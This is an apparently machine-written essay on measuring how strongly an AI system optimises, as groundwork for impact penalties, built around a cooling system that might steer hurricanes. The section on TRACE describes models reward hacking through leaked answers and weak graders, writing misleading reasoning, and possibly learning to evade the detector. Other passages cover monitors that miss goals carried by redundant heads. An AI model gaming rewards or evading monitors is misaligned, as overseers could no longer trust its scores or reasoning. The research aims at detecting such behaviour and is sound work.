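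A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* raised another difficulty, using the example of two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Yudkowsky's measure assigns vastly more bits to pressing the first button, though both are equally easy to press. The commenter also observed that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and concluded that finding the right default distribution is essentially the whole problem.

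Another critic objected that an observer who knew exactly how an optimiser works would find its results unsurprising, so its measured optimisation would be zero. The reply was that the observer must calculate the probabilities as if no optimiser were present, whatever they actually believe. A designer who uses this measure therefore has to keep predictions of the system's own behaviour out of γ.

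The available buttons also affect the measurement for hurricanes. If the building contained a weather-control machine with an on/off switch, half of all plans might turn it on, so counting plans would measure steering a hurricane as 1 bit of optimisation. Counting outcomes in a world without the system would still give about 20 bits. For a side variable, it is therefore safer to use how often the outcome would happen without the system as the reference. Weather records could provide a rough estimate for hurricanes, and a forecast could adjust it when a storm is already on its way.

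### Measures based on expected score

Yudkowsky's formula ignores the gaps between scores, so it seems natural to look for one that uses them. Such a measure should presumably change smoothly, not depend on the score's units, be zero when the expected score is unchanged, and rise whenever the expected score rises. It would also be convenient if the optimisation in a gamble were the average of the optimisation in its possible results.

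The only measures that meet all these conditions are shifted and rescaled versions of the expected score. They would be useless in a penalty, because subtracting a multiple of the expected score from the expected score leaves the ranking of plans unchanged if the penalty weight is low and reverses it if the weight is high.

Scott Garrabrant proposed giving up the averaging condition. His measure is the least disturbance that would have been enough to reach an expected score at least as high as the plan's. It measures disturbance by KL divergence, which is how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

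optimisation = the smallest KL divergence between γ and any distribution that scores at least as well

The designer has to know the actual scores as well as γ. The measure ignores disturbance beyond this minimum, so it assigns no extra optimisation to a plan that incidentally shuffles the weather. But if a plan steers hurricanes to reach a score that better fans could also reach, the measure assigns it only the small amount of optimisation needed for the fans. Like the other task-score measures, it fails to detect a dangerous plan when an easy, harmless one reaches the same score.

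### How complex the policy has to be

Another way to count is by the complexity of the rule the system follows. A policy is a rule that gives the system's next action for everything it might have seen so far. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, wanted to know whether behaviour alone could show that a policy has a goal. Every policy is perfect by some standard, because a goal can simply reward following that policy. Her measure removes this trick by subtracting the complexity of the goal:

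g = C(simplest policy that does at least as well) − C(goal) − D

C is the complexity of a program, based on its length. D is the KL divergence between a general-purpose set of starting beliefs and the beliefs attributed to the system. The goal and beliefs are the ones that maximise g. If the goal merely copies the policy, their complexities are about equal and g is near zero. g is large only when a simple goal requires a complicated policy.

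Once the goal and beliefs are fixed, g is essentially Yudkowsky's measure with policies in place of outcomes. The reference distribution gives each policy a weight of 2 to the power of minus its complexity, so one extra bit of length halves the weight. This is a principled way to weight plans, but it is impractical because no algorithm can find the length of the shortest program for every task. Kosoy's other version also penalises the use of time and memory, and the designer has to choose how large those penalties are.

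The measure could also miss a dangerous plan that is easy to state. If running every fan at full power at noon happened to steer hurricanes, a very short program could do it, so g would be low.

### How much a controller has to know

The XOR argument in the previous section covered one extreme case of how much information steering needs. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, derived a general limit that uses entropy, or uncertainty about the state of a system, measured in bits:

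ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C)

ΔH_closed is how far a controller can reduce entropy if it observes the system before acting, and ΔH_open is the most it can achieve without observing. The mutual information I(X; C) is the number of bits the controller's observations carry about the state.

Touchette and Lloyd illustrated the limit with an on-off switch that a controller can only flip or leave alone. If the controller does not know the switch's position, neither action reduces the uncertainty. One bit of information about the position lets it turn the switch on every time, which removes up to one bit of entropy.

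They also applied the limit to the logistic map, a one-line equation that can behave chaotically. If uncertainty doubles at each step, the controller must gather at least one bit per step to keep the uncertainty from growing. To hold the state within a range 0.01 wide, it must measure the state to within 0.005. A controller without this information "merely acts as a perturbation to the system", much as ordinary cooling perturbs the weather without controlling it. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) extended the approach to chaotic systems with many variables and used it to reduce drag in a turbulent flow along a wall.

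In *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, dr s (2023) argued that a single bit of observation can allow arbitrarily many bits of optimisation if the world has a rule that depends on whether the action matches the observation. If this is right, a designer can't rely on the limit to cap steering by restricting information, because a system with 5 bits of weather data could gain more than 5 bits of control in such a world.

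Suppose a machine has one hidden switch and 20 others, all in random positions. A controller that correctly guesses the hidden switch's position can set the other 20 as it likes; otherwise they stay random. Guessing blindly removes 10 bits of entropy on average. If the controller looks at the hidden switch first, it removes 20 bits, so one bit of observation adds 10 bits of control.

This doesn't violate Touchette and Lloyd's limit. ΔH_open is the best blind result over all starting distributions, including one where the hidden switch is certain to match the guess. In that case, the blind result is already 20 bits. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, a later paper on the same theorem, warns that the actual starting distribution is not enough to calculate this term. A designer therefore has to know what the system could do with its existing tools before setting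 a limit on its data.

Entropy also doesn't measure which outcomes a system makes more likely. If a storm is equally likely to hit any of 100 empty districts, and a system changes this so that it is equally likely to hit any of 100 crowded ones, the entropy stays the same.

### How well a goal predicts the behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, began with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps them predict its behaviour. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares two predictions of a system's actions. One assumes that the system chooses at random, and the other assumes that it pursues a goal U with some level of skill:

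MEG = max over β of the average of Σ [log π_β(action) − log(1/number of actions)]

The sum runs over the system's decisions. π_β is the most random policy that achieves a given expected score, so using it assumes as little as possible beyond that score. The parameter β sets the policy's skill. At β = 0 the policy is completely random, and as β rises it chooses the best action more often. A negative β makes bad actions more likely, so a system that reliably makes U as low as possible gets as high a value as one that maximises it.

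In the paper's example, cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse with equal probability. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time has a MEG of 0.19 nats (units based on natural logarithms), and one that always does so has a MEG of 0.69 nats, or 1 bit. MacDermott and colleagues proved that MEG doesn't change if the designer multiplies every score by a constant, and that it is zero for any goal the system cannot affect.

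If the designer uses MEG with the task score in the data-centre illustration, a system that always picks the same ordinary cooling plan gets about 3 bits, and one that always picks the same cooling-and-steering plan gets 23. In each case, the best prediction spreads its probability almost evenly over the equally good plans, so MEG gives nearly the same number of bits as Yudkowsky's share.

A designer who doesn't know the goal can name target variables instead, and MEG then uses whichever goal over those variables best predicts the behaviour. If the variable is the cheese, the mouse effectively either wants it, wants to avoid it or doesn't care. This version belongs to the side-variable family. The designer has to name hurricane landfalls as a variable, but doesn't have to guess where the system wants the hurricanes to go.

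In chaotic weather, ordinary cooling would look like steering if the goal could be fitted afterwards. MacDermott and colleagues note that every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions if the designer allows enough possible goals. In a single replay of the weather, each cooling plan leads to its own exact pattern of landfalls, so a goal that rewards that pattern would predict the plan almost perfectly.

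Testing the system in many kinds of weather should prevent this. A mouse that always goes left gets the cheese half the time and has a MEG of zero with respect to the cheese, although its movements are perfectly predictable. Similarly, a system that runs the fans identically in all weather will leave landfalls scattered. A system that steers has to change its actions with the weather to produce similar landfalls.

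Another result in the paper might help a designer detect steering early. If certain intermediate variables carry all of the system's influence on a later target, the system must appear at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the target. A designer could then check storm positions this week instead of waiting to see which factories close next year. The condition is demanding because it fails if the system can influence the target in any other way.

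MacDermott and colleagues tested their measure, MEG, in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. An agent has to reach a goal square while avoiding a cliff, and with probability 0.3 the wind pushes it one square further up. When they made the agent's actions more random, MEG fell towards zero. They also made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four, and MEG with respect to the true reward fell because more policies could do well. But when they used a small neural network to search for any goal that would explain the behaviour, MEG stayed high. The agent was still heading for the nearest goal squares, so it looked like an agent with a narrower goal than the one it had.

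Both errors from the data-centre illustration occur in the experiment on a small scale. When the task is easy, a measure based on the official score can understate how narrowly a system steers. A search over other goals can find a narrow aim that is only a harmless habit.

To compute MEG, the designer needs an environment in which to run different policies and observe the results, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that the computation may be intractable for large problems. The search over goals can also stop at a poor answer, so in general it gives only a lower bound on MEG. Two almost identical policies can have very different MEG if one early action leads them into different situations. If the designer leaves out the variable that the system is optimising, MEG may be misleadingly low.

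### Excess optimisation in small transformers

In 2024 Bostock, an independent researcher, tried measuring optimisation in very small transformers (18,000 to 402,000 parameters), the kind of neural network behind most language models. Bostock first trained them to predict the next number in a sequence that was 98% predictable from the previous 20 numbers. Bostock then used reinforcement learning to train them to write every second number, rewarding them when the number that followed was in a chosen set. Bostock used three different sets.

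To measure optimisation, Bostock compared the entropy of the following number in two cases, one with the model responding normally and one with its outputs randomised. The fall in entropy is the optimisation, here in nats. A certain amount is unavoidable for a given success rate. If a share q of the possible values count as successes and the model succeeds with probability p, the minimum is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

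This assumes that all values are equally likely when the outputs are random. When success is certain, the formula reduces to −ln q, which is Yudkowsky's measure in nats.

Anything above the minimum is excess optimisation. If six of eight values count as successes and a model succeeds 85% of the time, the minimum is 0.03 nats. A model could reach the same success rate by producing one successful value 85% of the time and one unsuccessful value 15% of the time. Its optimisation would then be 1.66 nats, showing that it was aiming at something much narrower than the reward required.

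Most of the trained models were close to the minimum for their own task. Bostock then tested them on one another's tasks. Some did well on a task they had not been trained for, sometimes better than a similarly sized model that had. Going by success rate alone, they would have appeared to have the right goal. But they applied more optimisation than their success rate implied, which distinguished them from models trained on that task, even where one task's rewarded values lay inside another's.

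This result comes closest to what a penalty on excess optimisation would need, because the designer has to know only the intended task and a measured outcome. But the outcome was a single number with a handful of possible values, and the formula works only for pass-or-fail tasks. Some models scored below the supposed minimum, which Bostock attributed to measurement error and to values not being equally likely. The method also misses any bias that training has built into a model's outputs that doesn't depend on what the model observes.

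Bostock also measured impact, using the KL divergence between the two cases instead of the fall in entropy. KL divergence can detect a policy that makes the future more spread out, which entropy reduction cannot, but it separated the models less well. The models were poor at estimating their own optimisation, and many underestimated it, which would be a serious fault in a system that had to calculate its own penalty.

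### Pushing the system off course

The measures so far are based on how improbable a result is, while Alex Flint's 2020 essay *The ground of optimization* focuses on how a system responds to disturbance. Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting states, called the basin of attraction, to a much smaller set of target states, and that continues to do so when disturbed along the way.

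One of his examples is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it will still arrive at the same answer. Billiard balls bouncing around a table come to rest in a particular arrangement, but moving one ball a few inches will probably lead to a different arrangement, so the table is not an optimising system.

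Flint gives no single formula. He describes robustness by the number of ways in which something can disturb the system without changing where it ends up, and by how large those disturbances can be. A designer could turn this into a number by counting how often the system recovers:

robustness = share of chosen disturbances after which the system still reaches the target

To calculate this measure, the designer needs a target, a list of disturbances and a safe way to apply them. In a simulated atmosphere, the designer could repeatedly move a storm 200 kilometres off its path. A system that was steering the storm would change its actions to try to bring it back, while an ordinary cooling system would not.

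This test would detect a controller that makes repeated corrections, such as the one Liu and colleagues used on the Lorenz models. But it could miss a single well-chosen change, like the one that redirected the simulated Hurricane Fiona, because the system doesn't correct for later disturbances. To detect such a change, the designer would have to alter the weather before the system chose its plan and see whether the plan changed to keep the same target.

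Flint's definition also covers systems that contain no planner. A ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley is an optimising system, though a weak one. Adding a robot that can lift the ball over any barrier lets the system recover from more kinds of disturbance. This increase is the relevant amount for a penalty, so a designer would need to run each test with and without the AI system.

Even that comparison may identify the wrong part as the optimiser, as Daniel Filan showed with two examples. A bottle cap makes water much more likely to stay in a bottle, so a definition based on that difference would call the cap an optimiser, though it is only a rigid object that someone designed to keep the water in. Filan's liver is harder to dismiss, because he could not earn money without it, and it is hard to think of anything else it could do that would raise his bank balance more. It still seems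 wrong to say that the liver is optimising his bank balance.

Yudkowsky's account can exclude the bottle cap, because describing it as a rigid object is simpler than describing it as having a goal. Flint excludes it because water that gets out has no tendency to go back in. He doesn't say whether the liver is an optimiser. He argues that the person and the surrounding economy form an optimising system, and that there is often no answer to which part does the optimising.

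The bottle cap is the less troubling case for a penalty. If an AI system built a wall that diverted storms, the wall would not be an optimiser, but the designer would still want the penalty to count the selection that put it there. The liver is a harder case because a penalty has to apply to a particular system. A data centre might host a company that is very good at trading shares. The company would fail without cooling, so comparing outcomes with and without the cooling system would attribute the company's profits to the cooling system.

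*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) uses the bottle cap to argue that whether something is an optimiser depends on its internal algorithm, not on how its outputs relate to its inputs. Filan also thought a better definition would have to involve internal details. He wanted one that people could check from a system's source code, because part of the reason for detecting an optimiser is to avoid running it.

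## Measuring optimisation inside the system

A cooling system can run its fans in a pattern that sends a hurricane into a city for at least three reasons. It may have chosen the pattern to cool the building and affected the hurricane by accident. It may have learned the pattern in training, where it happened to raise the score, and still repeat it. Or it may have forecast the weather under thousands of fan patterns and picked one that would bring the storm ashore.

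Repeating the test in different weather would expose luck, because the storm would usually go somewhere else. Habit and search are harder to tell apart. A system trained in many kinds of weather could have learned a suitable response to each, and would then behave like one that searches. The difference might appear only in weather unlike anything in its training, where a system relying on habit would probably fail and one that searches could still get the storm to the city.

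In *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, Filan gives a practical reason to look for optimisation inside a system. A developer who uses optimisation to train a controller, the network that turns observations into actions, may not notice that the finished controller also optimises. The controller might optimise a measure that has closely matched the reward so far, and cause unwelcome outcomes once the two diverge. Filan counts gradient ascent as an optimisation algorithm because he can see that each step improves its objective a little. In a later review of the essay, he wrote that he knew of no definition that would let people check every system in a similar way.

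One commenter suggested that an optimiser needs some awareness of a system's state, at least two actions it can take to affect that state, and a connection from awareness to action that tends to raise an objective. A bottle cap doesn't qualify because it senses nothing. A cooling system with weather reports and adjustable fans clearly has the first two parts, so whether it qualifies depends on the connection between them, which is internal.

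Another commenter argued that "optimiser" is only a label for things whose workings people don't understand, much as bubbles in boiling water look alive until someone learns the physics. Someone replied that UCB, a simple algorithm for choosing between options, still looks like an optimisation algorithm even to a person who fully understands it.

### The transparency proposal

Butterfly effects are one reason to measure optimisation inside the system. An answer in *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* warned that if a penalty left out butterfly effects because they are hard to predict, the system might have an incentive to cause them deliberately. The easiest solution the contributor saw was to restrict the system's ability to model the effects of its actions, which would also make it less useful.

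A comment on this problem, apparently by Filan, cited Chaotic Hurricanes as an illustration and proposed using transparency techniques, which are ways of working out what a neural network is computing from its internal activity. A designer would use them to detect when a system is deliberately optimising a part of the world that people don't want it to care about, such as who will be alive in the distant future. The designer could then tell a hurricane the system caused by accident from one it caused on purpose without estimating how rare either was, and perhaps before the system had acted.

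The comment warned that this might require philosophical advances, starting with an account of reference in cognition, which would explain what makes a state inside a system about one thing and not another. Suppose a group of artificial neurons becomes active whenever a hurricane is near. Its activity could stand for the hurricane, low air pressure, the power cuts that usually follow, or the word "hurricane" in a weather report. These tend to occur together, so a correlation won't show which of them the activity is about. People who don't exist yet are an even harder case, because the designer can't compare the activity with the people themselves.

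The proposal also needs a better understanding of optimisation. A system has to forecast storm tracks to protect its building, so finding a representation of hurricanes inside it is no evidence that it steers hurricanes. The designer would have to know whether the system uses the representation as a prediction or as a target, which requires understanding what it means to use something as a target.

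### Plans in chess and Sokoban networks

Researchers have made more progress on the narrower question of whether a network plans at all. They often begin by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts something, such as a future move, from the network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. To find out, researchers alter the activity and see whether the network's behaviour changes.

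Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with an explicit search through possible moves. They used only the network, which chooses a move in a single pass and still has a rating above 2,600 on the website Lichess. To favour positions where rules of thumb aren't enough, they selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version does not.

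Before the network had made its first move, a probe could predict its second with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a copy of the network with random weights. The network also relied on this information. Jenner and colleagues replaced the activity at the square where the second move would land with activity from a slightly altered position. In the tenth layer, this reduced the odds of the correct first move, on average, by enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. Replacing the activity at the most influential unrelated square would lower it from 50% to about 37%.

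These results show look-ahead only along a single line of play, in difficult positions that the researchers picked for the purpose. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the same engine's network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. Cruz also found evidence that it looks ahead along several lines of play, though its look-ahead varied greatly between positions.

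Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares, and one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that learned the game without a built-in model of how the board changes. For each square, their probes predicted whether the agent would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. Together these predictions formed a map of the agent's plan, which showed routes growing forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and the agent replacing a route that turned out to be blocked.

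Bush and colleagues then edited the plans. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and another 200 with two such routes for a box. The agent normally takes the short route. The researchers altered its internal activity to mark the short route as unused and to point the agent towards the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, and how often it did so after edits of similar size in random directions.

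| Layer edited | Agent's route, plan edit | Agent's route, random edit | Box's route, plan edit | Box's route, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The plan edits worked more often than the random edits in every layer, which is good evidence that the agent acts on the plans that the probes detect. The random edits' results varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, so the comparison is clearest for the box's route in layer 3.

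In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) partly worked out the algorithm inside another Sokoban network. Some channels in its memory hold future moves, and connections between these channels extend paths from the boxes and the targets. When a path is blocked, negative values at the obstacle spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so that an alternative path can replace it.

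A network can also find a good plan and not follow it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the Leela network would have chosen at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the winning move, sometimes an immediate checkmate, but the final output did not. Look-ahead was working normally in these positions, but the later layers increasingly favoured safe play. When the researchers pushed the network's activity away from that preference, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

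Rejected plans complicate any penalty on internal search. If a system works out how to aim a hurricane and then rejects the plan, the penalty would still count that work. But ignoring rejected plans would be risky, since a modest change in the system's preferences could lead it to adopt one.

### Plans in language models

The evidence for language models is more mixed. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) counts a model as planning only if an internal feature encodes a word the model will write later and also influences how the model gets to that word. Several models hold information about later words without appearing to depend on it.

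In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) had models complete rhyming couplets. At the break between the lines, probes could predict the coming rhyme in all three model families tested, and the signal was stronger in larger models. But altering the activity at that point showed that only Gemma-3-27B relied on it. The other models kept using the word they had to rhyme with, which left little need for a stored plan.

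*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes a similar gap in one experiment. For some models, probes could predict moderately well which animal the model would name in its next sentence, but editing the features the probes had found changed the animal in fewer than 10% of cases. The paper concludes that planning is unlikely in that setting. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), probes on a small model that wrote in an artificial grammar gave inconclusive results about long-range planning.

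In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) found a stronger effect in a 32-billion-parameter coding model. Each prompt listed two to four small programming tasks, such as checking a list for palindromes. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that carry information from one position in the text to another, and the researchers identified 122 whose output encoded the task the model was about to begin.

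They fed this output into a separate run of the same model and asked it to describe the operation. The description matched what the model went on to write about 60% of the time when the output came from the end of the line before the new task, and more than 90% of the time when it came from the indentation of the new line. When they inserted the output from the indentation into a program in another language, the model began the same task there 96% of the time. Another language model graded the results and gave credit for partial matches, so these figures are somewhat high.

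Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model repeatedly rereads the task in the prompt, compares it with what it has written so far and works on whatever is left, rather than storing its goal. In support of this, they redirected the model halfway through a task by changing what the 122 heads read from the prompt.

A designer who wanted to monitor or block a goal would also have to deal with duplication. The model kept working when the researchers hid the next task from nearly all the heads in the upper layers other than the 122. But hiding it from only those 122 did little harm, and performance didn't fall sharply until the task was hidden from 250 heads. A monitor on one set of heads could therefore miss a goal that reaches the output through others.

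### What a plan is for

In all the successful cases, the researchers knew the goal before they started. Chess and Sokoban have fixed rules for winning, and the coding prompts listed the tasks. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) also set the goal themselves, which was for a language model to reach a particular square on a grid. From the model's internal activity, they decoded a rough map, with approximate positions for the model and the goal, and plans several steps long. The model's actions broadly fitted what they decoded. A designer worried about hurricanes, however, is looking for a goal that nobody specified.

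*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that networks don't directly encode goals. Its experiment used up to 1,000 very simple networks, each trained on one of two tasks. A classifier given a network's weights identified which task it had learned no better than chance. The paper's explanation is that many different sets of weights can serve the same goal, so there is no common pattern for the classifier to detect.

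The experiment is weak evidence about larger systems, because the networks were tiny and the classifier was given only their weights. Most of the successful studies used a network's activity while it was running, which is a different and probably easier task. Sen Sharma and colleagues report that the heads they had found in coding tasks yielded informative descriptions of a misaligned model's intentions. That comes closer to what the transparency proposal requires, because the designer would not want the model to have those intentions.

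Even a complete plan can leave its purpose unclear. Suppose a probe on the data-centre system reveals a planned sequence of fan settings and a forecast that a storm will reach an industrial city a week later. The storm could be the goal of the plan or an expected by-product. A designer could test this by editing the system's internal forecast so that the same settings send the storm out to sea. The system would then look for new settings if the storm was the goal, and keep the old ones if it was a by-product. But to make that edit, the designer has to know which activity in the system represents the storm's path, which is the problem of reference again.

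### Effort as a cheaper measure

Calculating a penalty also requires a number for how strongly the network optimised, which probes don't provide. The 92% figure for chess measures only how well the researchers could read a plan. An easier approach is to measure the effort behind a plan by counting search steps, candidate plans or words of written reasoning.

Counting candidate plans works in the simplest case, where a system draws N plans at random from the reference distribution and keeps the best. This typically applies about log₂ N bits of optimisation, so reaching 20 bits takes about a million tries. The count becomes misleading when the system uses a more efficient search method. In the Hurricane Fiona experiment, 1,000 steps of gradient descent sent the simulated storm to a different coast, while 1,000 random changes never came close to doing so. A penalty on the number of attempts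 would have treated both searches the same.

Counting search steps also leaves out work already done in training. The Leela chess network runs no explicit search when used alone, so its count would be zero even though it looks ahead internally. The amount of computation is more informative within a single system. When Bush and colleagues made the Sokoban agent stand still for five steps before acting, the plans decoded from its activations became more accurate while it waited.

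Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the length of that reasoning is easy to measure. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) looked for a better measure of effort than length, one that could detect reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through a loophole without doing the intended task. They assumed that exploiting a loophole is usually easier than solving the real problem, so a cheating model should need less of its reasoning.

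The TRACE method cuts a model's reasoning off at several points, forces it to answer immediately, and records how often the answer earns the reward. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of this success rate plotted against the share of the reasoning used. Suppose an honest model succeeds 10% of the time until it has written 90% of its reasoning, and always succeeds after that. Its score is 0.19. A cheating model that makes the same jump after only 10% of its reasoning scores 0.91.

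Wang and colleagues trained models with one of four loopholes:

- a maths problem came with its answer, disguised as the problem's number
- the program that marked the maths accepted any negative number
- a coding problem came with its solution and an instruction not to use it
- the program that marked the code accepted anything containing the word "else"

To confirm which responses were hacks, the TRACE experiments either gave the model a wrong hint or marked its answer without the loophole. TRACE flagged a response if its score was higher than the model's average before this training. For comparison, a larger language model read the full reasoning and judged whether it was honest.

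The results use the F1 score, which combines the share of hacks that a method catches with the share of the cases it flags that are really hacks, and has a maximum of 1. In one test on a model with 3 billion parameters and leaked answers, TRACE scored nearly 1.0 in maths, compared with about 0.7 for the model that read the reasoning. In coding, TRACE scored 0.6 and the other model less than 0.1. TRACE also exceeded 0.8 in maths when only a quarter or half of the training data had a loophole.

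The cheating models differed from the honest ones in needing less of their reasoning to earn the reward, so a penalty that simply rose with effort would have been larger for the honest models. The length of the reasoning didn't reveal the cheating, and neither did the KL divergence from the original model, which changed in much the same way for honest and cheating models.

That pattern depends on how easy the loophole is to exploit. When Wang and colleagues disguised the leaked answer as a short calculation, the model took longer to learn to use it, but it eventually earned nearly the full reward even when the calculation had three steps. A loophole that the model has to work out is also more likely to appear in its written reasoning, where a large monitor can catch it.

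Written reasoning is an imperfect record of how a model reached its answer. In one example, a cheating model worked out that a horse in a chess puzzle would earn 2 carrots, then gave a spurious argument for 0, which was the leaked answer. TRACE can detect this because it cuts the reasoning short and tests what the model would answer at that point, but it needs reasoning to cut. One small model learned to skip the reasoning entirely, so Wang and colleagues had to leave it out of one comparison. TRACE could also mistake an honest model for a cheating one if the model keeps writing long after it has found the answer.

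Building the TRACE score into the penalty itself might teach a model to evade it. Wang and colleagues expect that a model trained against the score would learn to exploit the loophole only at the end of its reasoning, where TRACE would no longer detect it, though they have not tested this.

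## Trading optimisation off against the intended outcome

A measure of optimisation restrains a system only once the designer decides how it should affect the choice of plan. The designer can penalise every bit of optimisation, penalise only the bits beyond what the task requires, cap the total, or limit the time and computing power used to find a plan.

In the data-centre illustration, ordinary cooling scores 0.90 and takes 3 bits, while cooling with steering scores 0.95 and takes 23. Doing nothing scores 0 and takes 0 bits.

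### A price per bit

Under the simplest rule, the system picks the plan with the highest value of

U − λ × bits

Ordinary cooling is then worth 0.90 − 3λ, and cooling with steering is worth 0.95 − 23λ. Ordinary cooling beats doing nothing if λ is below 0.30. Steering adds 0.05 to the score but takes 20 more bits, so it is worth less than ordinary cooling if λ is above 0.0025. Any weight between 0.0025 and 0.30 gives the right choice, but no weight did when the penalty measured the movement of air.

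The range shrinks if the same system also has harder tasks. Some legitimate tasks are narrow targets. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, discuss Yudkowsky's example of an AI system that has to put two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a plate and do nothing else. A plan chosen at random would almost certainly fail. Suppose the data-centre system has a legitimate task that takes 40 bits and scores 0.90. It will attempt this task only if λ is below 0.0225.

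| λ | Ordinary cooling | Cooling and steering | 40-bit task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.897 | 0.927 | 0.86 | Steers hurricanes |
| 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.50 | Does both tasks as intended |
| 0.05 | 0.75 | −0.20 | −1.10 | Cools, but abandons the 40-bit task |
| 0.40 | −0.30 | −8.25 | −15.10 | Does nothing |

Steering takes 20 extra bits, so λ must exceed one twentieth of the gain in score to prevent it. Allowing the 40-bit task requires λ below 0.0225, so no value works once steering adds more than 0.45. In the original illustration, steering can add at most 0.10 to the score for ordinary cooling, because scores stop at 1. But in a severe heat wave, ordinary cooling might score only 0.45 while steering still brought the score to 0.95, a gain of 0.50.

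A designer could use a different weight for each task. But to choose the weights, the designer would have to know roughly how much optimisation each task warrants, and could then exempt that amount from the penalty instead.

### Charging only for the excess

Let b be the number of bits that the task requires when the system does it in the intended way. A penalty on excess optimisation is

U − λ × max(0, bits − b)

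With b set to 3 for cooling and 40 for the harder task, neither task incurs a penalty, so λ no longer has an upper limit. In the heat wave, any λ above 0.025 makes ordinary cooling better than steering.

The difficulty now is estimating b, and underestimating it has different effects from overestimating it. If the designer sets b at 30 for the 40-bit task, the system incurs a penalty of 10λ for doing the task properly and gives up if λ is above 0.09. Steering would still add 20λ to the penalty, so the underestimate doesn't make steering more attractive. If the designer sets b at 13 for ordinary cooling, the first 10 bits of steering are not penalised, and λ has to be above 0.005 to prevent steering. At 23, steering is not penalised at all and no value of λ can prevent it. A designer who is unsure should therefore choose a low b and a moderate λ.

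The system itself is a poor choice to estimate b, because a higher value would raise its net score. The designer could instead take a plan that skilled operators would accept and measure its bits with the same reference distribution. This works for cooling but not for the strawberries, which nobody knows how to make. The designer could also use a separate planner that has no weather data. That planner reaches its score without aiming storms, so the bits for that score are a reasonable allowance, at least for hurricanes.

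The allowance must also be based on a score that ordinary methods can reach. If the operators demand 0.95 and only steering achieves it, an accurate estimate of the optimisation required is 23 bits, and an allowance that large permits the attack. Setting b from the 0.90 plan avoids this, but also penalises a harmless new arrangement of fans that takes 23 bits. The system would adopt that arrangement only if it added more than 20λ to the score.

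### Choosing at random from the best plans

A cap of 10 bits would rule out the 23-bit plan without any penalty on optimisation. But the system could still search all the plans under the cap and choose the one with the highest score, and that plan might do other damage that the score leaves out.

In a paper for a 2016 workshop, Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a cap that also limits this kind of damage. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives her motivating example of a system that has to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. Her proposed system, the quantiliser, picks an action at random from the best fraction q of the reference distribution γ.

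The rule follows from a simple requirement. Suppose the designer knows nothing about the hidden harm that each plan does, except that it is never negative and that its average over γ is tolerable. Whatever the harm turns out to be, the designer wants

expected harm of the system's choice ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of a random plan from γ

All the harm might come from a single plan. To meet the requirement in that case, the system must never choose a plan more than 1/q times as often as γ does:

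P(plan) ≤ γ(plan)/q

This limit is also sufficient, because if no plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely, the average harm cannot grow by more than that factor. To get the highest expected score within the limit, the system gives the best plan as much probability as the limit allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. The plans that receive probability are then exactly the best fraction q of γ, so the system is a quantiliser.

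If a designer has a base policy with an acceptable expected loss and knows nothing else about the harm, no other method gets a higher score than quantilization for the same worst-case guarantee. Carey (2019) sets out this result in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* and credits it to Taylor. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* considers it the important part of Taylor's work.

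The table applies the rule to the data centre. Where plans tie, the quantiliser picks among them in proportion to γ.

| q | Chance of cooling | Chance of steering | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a random plan) | 12.5% | 2⁻²⁰, about 1 in a million | 0.11 |
| 1/8 | 100% | 2⁻²⁰ | 0.90 |
| 2⁻¹⁰ | 100% | 2⁻¹³, or 1 in 8,192 | 0.90 |
| 2⁻²⁰ | 100% | 1 in 8 | 0.91 |
| 2⁻²³ | 100% | Certain | 0.95 |

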